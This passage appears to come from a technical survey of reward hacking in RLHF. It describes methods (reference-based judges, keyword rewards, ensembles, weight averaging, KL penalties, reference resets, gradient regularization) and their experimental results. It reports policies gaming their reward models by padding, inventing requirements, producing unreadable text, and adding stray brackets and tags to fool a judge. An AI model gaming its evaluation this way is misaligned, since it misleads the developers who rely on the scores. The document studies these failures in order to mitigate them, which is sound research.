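The cancellation argument applies only when a reward model scores the response and the reference separately. When a generative judge reads them together, the reference can add information. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that references from leading models made weaker LLM judges substantially more accurate. High-quality references written by people also helped stronger judges.

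*Writing-Zero* combines such a judge with a reference that keeps up with the policy. Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write in Chinese with an algorithm they call Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). Each update works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares each response with the reference, writes a critique and scores both from 0 to 10.
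4. A response that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other response gets −1. There is no division by the standard deviation.
5. The algorithm drops the prompt if the results are too one-sided, meaning that the advantages add up to more than 9 in either direction.

The last step prevents an unusually good or bad reference from pushing all the responses the same way. Its drawback is that it affects many prompts. If the judge ranked the 16 responses consistently, a random reference would be too close to the top or bottom for roughly two prompts in five.

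Jia and colleagues first considered using a good response from an earlier round as the reference. They rejected this because the policy soon surpassed it, creating the weak-reference problem described above. A reference from the current group avoids this problem, since about half of the other responses should beat it however good the policy becomes.

They compared this policy with one trained by ordinary GRPO on a scalar reward model. They also measured how much of each response was unnecessary explanation or praise of the text itself.

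| | Scalar reward model, GRPO | Pairwise judge, BRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of explanations | 417 | 58 |
| Score on the team's writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |

Explanations made up 22% of the average response under the scalar reward and less than 5% under BRPO. The two quality scores disagree. The researchers regard the scalar-reward policy's high score on WritingBench, a public benchmark, as inflated by reward hacking, because they found that the policy began to produce largely unreadable text early in training. Their own test uses another learned reward model, which they trained on human preferences and found to agree well with human ratings.

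People also compared two policies trained from a stronger starting model that had already learned to write from examples. They preferred the BRPO version on 28 prompts and the scalar version on 18, and rated them equal on the other 120. This difference is much smaller than the one between the policies in the table.

The pairwise judge succeeded even though it agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. But the experiment changed the judge, the training algorithm, the form of the reward and the selection of prompts at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reference answer.

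Unlike a fixed reference, one from the policy's own group also can't reveal that the whole group has become worse. If all 16 responses contain the same padding, the reference contains it too. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that win rates within a group always add up to a constant. The average reward therefore stays the same whether the policy is improving or deteriorating, and developers need an outside measure to tell which.

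A judge that compares two answers can also be manipulated. For example, the Llama policy that invented requirements and then satisfied them had trained against such a judge.

### Checking for the content of the reference

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use the reference differently, as a source of items that a program can check. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), needs no reward model during training. A language model first lists the key points of a reference answer and extracts short keywords for each. The program then finds these keywords in the policy's response and calculates

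score for a key point = longest matching sequence / longer of the two keyword lists.

The matching sequence must follow the reference's order but can skip keywords. Suppose the reference lists three magnetic metals: iron, nickel and cobalt. A response that lists them once in this order scores 3/3, or 1. One that gives the list twice scores only 3/6, because its keyword list is twice as long.

When the researchers instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include more of them. It averaged 17.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

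The content score makes up half of the reward. The other half comes from small programs, also written by a language model, that check style features such as formatting and length. Jiang and colleagues trained several Qwen models with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and compared RLVRR with a leading scalar reward model.

| Starting model | Average score, scalar reward model | Average score, RLVRR |
|---|---|---|
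| 3 billion parameters, base | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 33.7 | 36.4 |
| 7 billion, base | 37.3 | 39.8 |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 44.5 | 46.4 |

With the 3-billion-parameter base model, responses under RLVRR first grew longer, then shortened and stabilized. Under the scalar reward model, they kept growing. The researchers take this as evidence of resistance to reward hacking. But the style programs check length directly, which gave the policy a target length to return to, much as the length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues tested in 2023 did.

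Most of that model's gain came from two benchmarks that test how well a model follows specific instructions, where it scored 4.9 and 3.6 points higher. It gained 1.3 and 1.6 points on the two that compare whole answers with another model's. The quality of the reference also mattered. When a weaker language model wrote the references and extracted the checks, the average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, almost the same as the average with the scalar reward model.

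Under keyword matching, a response that lists cobalt, iron and nickel is as correct as the reference but scores only 2/3, while one that denies the reference's metals are magnetic can score 1. The method also has clear limits for creative or emotional writing, since two good letters of condolence may share very few keywords. Using three references for each prompt and taking the best match for each key point allows some variety, but raised the average only from 30.7 to 31.1.

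A policy trained this way also gets the highest reward by reproducing the reference's keywords and style, and gets no extra reward for writing a better answer than the reference. This limits how far it can exploit the score, but also how much it can learn beyond the references.

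## Reward model ensembles and pessimistic scores

A reference answer limits how much a policy can gain from a flaw in the reward model. Another defense is to score each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, in the hope that they don't all have the same flaw. Researchers usually train the members on the same preference pairs and vary only the random seed, which sets the initial values of any new weights and the order of the training data. If the members disagree about a response, a developer can give it a low score, so the policy gains little from a response that only one member overrates.

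### Why the members disagree

Training pushes every ensemble member to fit the same labels, so the members give similar scores to responses like those in the data, but nothing makes them agree about other responses. Suppose the longer answer in a typical training pair is 1.5 times as long as the other, and one member gives it a bonus of 0.5 points while another gives it 0.7. If both bonuses rise with the logarithm of length, an answer eight times as long as another gets 2.6 extra points from the first member and 3.6 from the second, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 points to 1.0.

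Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. On the two tasks with preference pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points.

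The differences appeared when the team used the reward models for best-of-n sampling. In the table, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picks the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and other reward models score its choice.

| Samples | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
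| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared once a reward model with different pretraining scored the same summaries. Two reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that shared their pretraining. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

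### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble gives every response several scores, and the policy needs a single reward. Three rules are common:

- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus λ × variance, where the variance measures how far the members' scores are spread and λ sets the size of the penalty

The last two are called conservative or pessimistic because they lower the reward when the members disagree. The table shows all three applied to an ensemble of three reward models, with λ = 0.5.

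| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| Long answer, overrated by two members | 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| Long answer, overrated by all three | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 1.90 |

When two of the three members overrate the long answer, the mean still favors it, but the minimum favors the better answer. The variance penalty also favors the better answer if λ is above about 0.31. When all three members overrate the long answer, every rule favors it, and the variance penalty is almost zero because the members agree.

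The minimum also requires the members' scores to have a common zero. The Bradley-Terry loss lets each member add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one member happens to score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum always comes from that member and the rest have no influence. Such offsets distort the variance as well. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss,

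η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²,

which pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero. The mean doesn't need this correction under GRPO, because any constant cancels within the group.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β) over the members).

The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), so λ = 1/(2β). The derivation assumes the true reward might be worse than the ensemble's estimate and uses β to limit how much worse. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so developers would not have to tune λ.

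That choice can penalize an answer too heavily when the members disagree. With β = 0.1, λ is 5, and the long answer with scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of about −0.8, well below its lowest score. The exact formula gives 0.6. The variance estimate is also rough with five members, with a typical error of 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the rest of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a handful of scores. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not train a policy with the rule.

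### Where pessimism worked

The strongest results for the conservative rules come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used the same kind of setup as Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. Because human labelers often disagree, they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed.

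Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data with different seeds. In the main experiments, the members had only 44 million parameters each. The researchers optimized against the ensembles using either best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats), or 3,000 steps of PPO.

In best-of-n sampling, all three rules gave a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model did, and up to about 75% higher with the noisy labels. The gold reward never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

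Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it and gave a higher final gold reward than the alternatives, but the gold reward still fell. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the fall and barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

Disagreement among the ensemble members during PPO helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 was added. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding responses that some members overrated.

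Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little. Ensembles also helped when the members had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, and with different amounts of training data. A developer can therefore combine an ensemble with a larger reward model or more comparisons.

These experiments suited ensembles in one respect, because the gold model that labeled the pairs also defined true quality. The labels therefore had no consistent bias for every member to learn, and the reversed ones were wrong at random. Human labelers who tend to choose longer answers make errors that consistently favor length, and five reward models trained on their choices are likely to learn the same preference.

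### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with human-labeled preferences. They compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. They trained policies with PPO at several KL penalty strengths and used a larger reward model, trained on the same preference pairs, as the gold reward.

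The table shows results for conversations with an assistant, using the smallest reward models (220 million parameters) and the mean of the members' scores.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

In each row, the policy can move further from its starting point than in the row above. With a single reward model, the gold reward was already falling at a penalty coefficient of 0.05. With an ensemble of models from different pretraining seeds, it was still rising at 0.05 and peaked higher before it also fell. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward was still rising under both kinds of ensemble at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01, but had begun to fall under a single model.

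The gold model may have scored the answers too high, because it was trained on the same pairs as the reward models. When a separate language model judged the answers instead, more of the PPO policies showed a decline.

Best-of-n sampling gave the same ranking. With 64 samples and the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. The last option is much more expensive, since the developer has to train several language models from scratch.

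The choice of rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually matched or beat the alternatives, while the minimum was generally worse. The conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summaries. This may be because small models make larger random errors, which would leave more for a conservative rule to correct.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that the ensembles had missed. They examined the outputs of policies during training against ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models, each pretrained differently.

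| Task | What changed during training |
|---|---|
| Conversations | The share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled, as did the longest passage copied from the post |
| Factual summaries of news articles | Summaries became much shorter and contained fewer numbers |

The ensemble did not stop any of these changes, because its members all rewarded them. The labelers preferred slightly longer summaries, but training took this preference far beyond anything in the data. On the news articles, the models rewarded factual consistency, and a summary that says very little contains few errors. Ensembles hardly helped on that task, probably because all the reward models favored the same simple strategy.

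Disagreement between members is a poor warning in such cases because they can all extrapolate in the same direction. In the earlier length example, one member gave the very long answer 2.6 extra points and the other 3.6. Taking the minimum still leaves a bonus of 2.6 points for length.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models must keep all five in memory and score every rollout five times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the members' weights into a single network, so only one model has to be stored and run. The averaged network is also a good reward model because the members start from the same pretrained model and their weights stay close together. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a poor reward model. WARM therefore can't use members with different pretraining seeds, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful.

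Weight averaging reduces the influence of features that only some members learn, and it does so more than score averaging. In a simplified model of the network, if a fraction p of training runs learn to use a feature, averaging the members' scores keeps a fraction p of its influence, while averaging their weights keeps p². A feature learned in 20% of runs therefore keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. A feature learned in every run keeps its full influence under both methods. Ramé and colleagues regard such features as the reliable ones, but a preference for length could easily be among them.

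"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tested policies trained to summarize Reddit posts with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Averaging the weights of six reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. The resulting policy won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had labeled the training pairs, so these comparisons would not reveal a bias already present in the labels.

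Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the four additional models were less accurate.

### Several outputs on one network

Another way to save memory is to give one reward model several output layers, or heads, each producing its own score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a network with three heads and used the lowest score as the reward. The policy and the reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

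Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell, as expected. The three heads did better, reaching about the same gold reward as three separate reward models combined by taking their minimum score, while using much less memory and training time. The experiments covered only small ensembles and one set of instructions, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest that adding more heads could introduce more noise than useful variety.

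The heads all use the same internal features, so their scores should differ less than those of separate networks. LoRA adapters, a compromise between the two, are small sets of weights added throughout the network, so each ensemble member can change how the model processes the text without needing a full copy of it. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

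### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A developer can also estimate uncertainty without training any additional members. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, call their method AdvPO. It uses the list of numbers e that the reward model's last layer produces for a response, just before the network converts it into a score. The uncertainty is

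uncertainty = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = c · I + the sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the preference data.

Here b and c are constants, and I is the identity matrix. The formula compares a new response with those in the preference data. If c is 1 and e has length 1, a response whose e points in a direction absent from the data has an uncertainty of b. The uncertainty falls to b/10 if 99 training responses have the same e, and to b/100 if 9,999 do.

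AdvPO doesn't subtract this uncertainty from each response separately, which would discourage the policy from trying anything unfamiliar. It considers all the final-layer weights that are plausible given the data and finds those under which the policy's average lead over a set of reference answers is smallest. The policy then trains to increase

average lead − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where g is the average e of the policy's responses minus the average e of the references. Unfamiliar features on different responses can cancel in the average, so the penalty is milder. The references also affect what the policy learns, because they help determine the penalty.

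The researchers first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model. On both conversations and summaries, the gold reward peaked and then fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO during the recorded training. AdvPO also kept the policy much closer to its starting point. The researchers then trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labelers compared the resulting policies. The table shows AdvPO's wins and losses; the remaining comparisons were ties.

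| Opponent | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| Ensemble with a variance penalty | 43.0% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

AdvPO did far worse on summaries without the reference answers, and PPO did better with them, so much of AdvPO's advantage there came from those answers. The comparison with the ensemble is also somewhat uneven, because the ensemble used three 3-billion-parameter models to match the total size, and each was probably a worse judge than AdvPO's single 7-billion-parameter model.

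Like an ensemble, AdvPO's formula detects only uncertainty caused by a lack of data. If labelers often chose padded answers, more comparisons from the same labelers would lower the estimated uncertainty for padded answers, but the reward model would still score them too high.

### Newer tests

The measurements from the 2023 and 2024 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used small, older models. None of the experiments trained a policy with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so could magnify even a small variance penalty.

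Ensembles have since become a standard baseline for other methods. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compared its method with all three rules, using five reward models, and with a weight average of six. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compared ensembles with a single reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, that estimates its own uncertainty.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to DPO. A policy trained with DPO implies a score for each response, based on how much more probable the response has become. The method trains several policies and subtracts an average for each prompt from their implied scores, so that the scores share a common zero and can be compared. It then takes the lowest score.

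Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build caution into the reward model itself. Their model, BNRM, describes each response by a set of factors θ that can't be negative, and computes

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

where the weights Φ are the same for all responses and can't be negative either. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it learns a probability distribution for each factor and weight instead of a single value. The training loss pulls these distributions toward a starting assumption that most values are close to zero. The model should therefore use a factor only if the preference data give it good reason to. Duan and colleagues hope that this removes incidental features such as length without anyone having to name them.

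They compared it with an ordinary reward model and an ensemble, all built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on 40,000 examples. The table shows how often each picked the preferred response.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |

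The three benchmarks on the right use data from other sources, where a shortcut learned in training is less likely to work. BNRM's advantage over the ensemble was smaller with a newer Gemma model, at 77.2% to 75.1% on held-out pairs. On a test set whose rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, BNRM reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123.

Duan and colleagues also tested BNRM under optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking as the KL divergence increased, while BNRM's choices continued to match the gold reward. They also used BNRM to train Llama-3.1-8B with PPO. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers in 50% of comparisons and the starting model's in 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and preferred the trained policy in 51% of their judgments and the starting model in 31%.

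These comparisons were against the untrained policy, so they show that training on BNRM can improve a policy, but not that the ordinary reward model would have done worse. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks also rose, but nearly all of the increase came from TriviaQA and a reading comprehension test. The PPO results are for finished policies, so they don't show whether BNRM delays reward hacking or how high the gold reward could have risen. Duan and colleagues' evidence that BNRM is more accurate is stronger than their evidence that it withstands long training.

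*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty that grows as the reward model's internal representation of a response moves away from those of the starting policy's responses. The formula closely resembles the one for AdvPO's uncertainty, with the starting policy's responses in place of the preference data. The penalty makes scores pessimistic for unfamiliar responses, but it also holds the policy near its starting point, even when an unfamiliar response is better.

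## Limiting how far the policy moves from its start

The KL penalty is a general way to keep a policy away from unfamiliar text. A reward model should be more accurate on responses like those the labelers compared, and the starting policy usually writes such responses. But the penalty applies to every change in the policy, whether the score behind the change is right or wrong. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much it helps, and newer methods are designed to restrict the policy more selectively.

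### What the penalty does to an error

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty has a short derivation. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

J(π) = average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_start),

where π_start is the starting policy. Now define a candidate

π*(y) = π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

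r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_start(y)) + β · log Z.

Substituting this into J(π) cancels π_start and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

This formula has no term for true quality, and the coefficient β only sets how strongly the score reweights the answers. An error of e points in an answer's score therefore multiplies that answer's odds by exp(e/β).

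Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, a good one worth 1 point and a bad one worth 0, and the reward model overrates the bad answer by 2 points.

| | Share of bad answers, correct scores | Share of bad answers, one overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 27% | 73% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The stronger penalty (β = 1) limits both the damage when the scores are wrong and the improvement when they are correct. With the wrong scores, no value of β makes the good answer more common than it was at the start.

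### A penalty that works like stopping early

Lowering β moves the ideal policy along a single path away from the start. With λ = 1/β, the average gold reward changes along this path at the rate

d(average gold reward) / dλ = Cov(gold reward, score),

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own responses. It is positive as long as the higher-scoring responses tend to be better. The gold reward therefore rises at first if the score is any good, peaks where the covariance reaches zero, and falls if it turns negative. The penalty determines where on this path the policy ends up, but a developer could reach the same point by training without a penalty and stopping in time, provided that training follows the same path.

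Gao and colleagues trained a policy with several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent copy of itself. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why.

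Liu and colleagues likewise found no benefit from the penalty with their 14-billion-parameter judge, using four coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a strong enough penalty did stop the decline. With a single reward model, this took a coefficient of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement.

These results are compatible if the penalty works mainly like early stopping. A weak penalty lets the policy move past the peak, while a very strong one stops it well before. The right strength also depends on the reward model's training data, because the KL divergence the data can support grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues may not have tried a strong enough penalty.

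GRPO also makes the same coefficient weaker than it looks. It divides the scores by the group's standard deviation s but doesn't divide the penalty, so the effective penalty is β · s points per nat. If s is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.1 subtracts only 0.01 points per nat. The penalty is therefore weaker when the scores in a group are close together. Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO included the division by s.

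The KL penalty's benefit can't come only from stopping early, however. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies on general instructions with and without the penalty, using Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They used each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it. The penalty still raised the final win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 44.2% to 52.8%.

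A likely reason is that real training doesn't follow the ideal path exactly. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A KL penalty discourages these changes, which could otherwise make the text worse. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained only for length also won fewer comparisons without a KL penalty.

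The penalty helps more when the policy can easily exploit the reward. On elementary math problems, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small LLM judge that was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, its true accuracy rose to 55.5%. But when a program checked the answers, a smaller policy reached a final accuracy of 44.2% with the penalty, compared with 52.1% without it.

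### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

A limit on KL divergence can fail completely if the score sometimes contains enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues proved this for heavy-tailed scores, meaning that for every t > 0,

exp(t·x) · P(score > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given score shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as that score rises. If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with an average score above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. The theorem also assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, as it does for an ordinary reward model.

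The proof uses a policy that makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Raising the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of scoring above 100,000 to one in ten thousand also adds about 15 points, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the starting policy's scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

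True quality hardly changes in this example because nearly all the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true quality is light-tailed, its average must return to the starting level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy gets no better. This result doesn't require quality and error to be independent.

Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Another of their theorems shows that true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it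 started, because the top scores go to mediocre responses with large errors.

Kwa and colleagues tested real reward models on random text as well as on the chat model responses described earlier, whose scores were nearly normal. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models. The scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter model again looked light-tailed, while those from Starling 7B were ambiguous.

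They also searched for text that Starling would score far too high. The highest-scoring text they found got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary responses. The chat model was so unlikely to write this text that a policy using it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

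The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists near the start, but training may not find it. Developers can also rule out this failure by bounding the reward, for example by using the win probability against a reference answer, which can't exceed 1. The tested reward models appeared light-tailed, so the more immediate problem is the one in the two-answer example, where the reward model systematically overrates bad responses.

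### Resetting the reference policy

If the reference is fixed, the penalty grows as the policy improves. With reference resets, the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, so the penalty starts again from zero. Researchers introduced resets for reasoning tasks, to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward.

The formula for the ideal policy suggests that this should add nothing new. If each round of training reaches its ideal policy, the policy after k rounds is

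π_k(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β).

This is the ideal policy for a fixed reference with a penalty of β/k. Five rounds with β = 0.3 should therefore give the same result as one long run with β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction by training policies to summarize Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results. The two approaches reached roughly the same proxy reward, as predicted, but the resets produced a much higher gold reward. No fixed penalty matched the resets, and neither did a penalty that weakened on the same schedule. The table shows how often the policies' summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

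| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Three of the four policies improved substantially. The gold reward at a given KL divergence also rose, so distance alone doesn't determine it, although it had seemed to in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The route training takes can also matter.

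The proposed explanation is that longer training between resets moves the policy to a flatter region, where small changes to its weights make little difference to the score. After each reset, the gradient (which sets the direction and size of each weight update) grew sharply, then shrank once the reward had leveled off. The score became less sensitive to random changes in the weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next round could start with a more reliable reward. Most of this benefit appears only after the score has stopped improving. The researchers found that longer intervals helped but took too much compute, so they reset the reference every 200 steps.

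### Penalizing large gradients

Training can also favor flat regions directly, by maximizing

average score − γ · ‖gradient‖²,

where ‖gradient‖ is the gradient's size and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues call this gradient regularization and use it without a KL penalty.

Their argument is that when two answers are nearly the same, their true quality should be similar. If the reward model gives them very different scores, at least part of the difference must be an error. They prove that such pairs raise the Bradley-Terry loss by at least

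2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P.

Here D is the largest true difference between two such similar answers, K is a score gap larger than D, and P is the share of pairs whose scores differ by more than K. For example, if D is 0.5, K is 3 and P is 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.022. A policy in a flatter region should produce fewer pairs with score gaps above K.

Computing the penalty exactly would be expensive, so each update approximates it in three steps:

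1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights slightly, by ε · g₁, and compute a second gradient g₂ on the same responses.
3. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

If γ equals ε, as in the math experiments, the last expression is g₂, so the policy learns from the gradient at a slightly worse set of weights. This adds little to the total time, since an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

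The next table compares policies trained on general instructions. GPT-4.1-nano labeled the training pairs and judged the final answers against reference answers.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
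| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, but most of its leads were small. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the middle size, including training new reward models, the KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. Gradient regularization beat it each time, but by only 1.6 to 3.2 points, and it lost to reference resets when the reward model was most accurate.

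The advantage was larger in the math experiment with the LLM judge, where accuracy reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5% under the KL penalty. In runs without regularization, the gradient also grew as reward hacking began. A developer could watch for this growth without knowing the true reward.

The theory has gaps for language models. It assumes that answers vary continuously, with a meaningful distance between them, and it doesn't rule out a region where the score is flat but wrong. A smooth preference for longer answers could create such a region, because adding a sentence changes the score only gradually. The experiments with learned preferences can't settle this because they limited responses to 106 tokens.

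### Staying where the reward model has data

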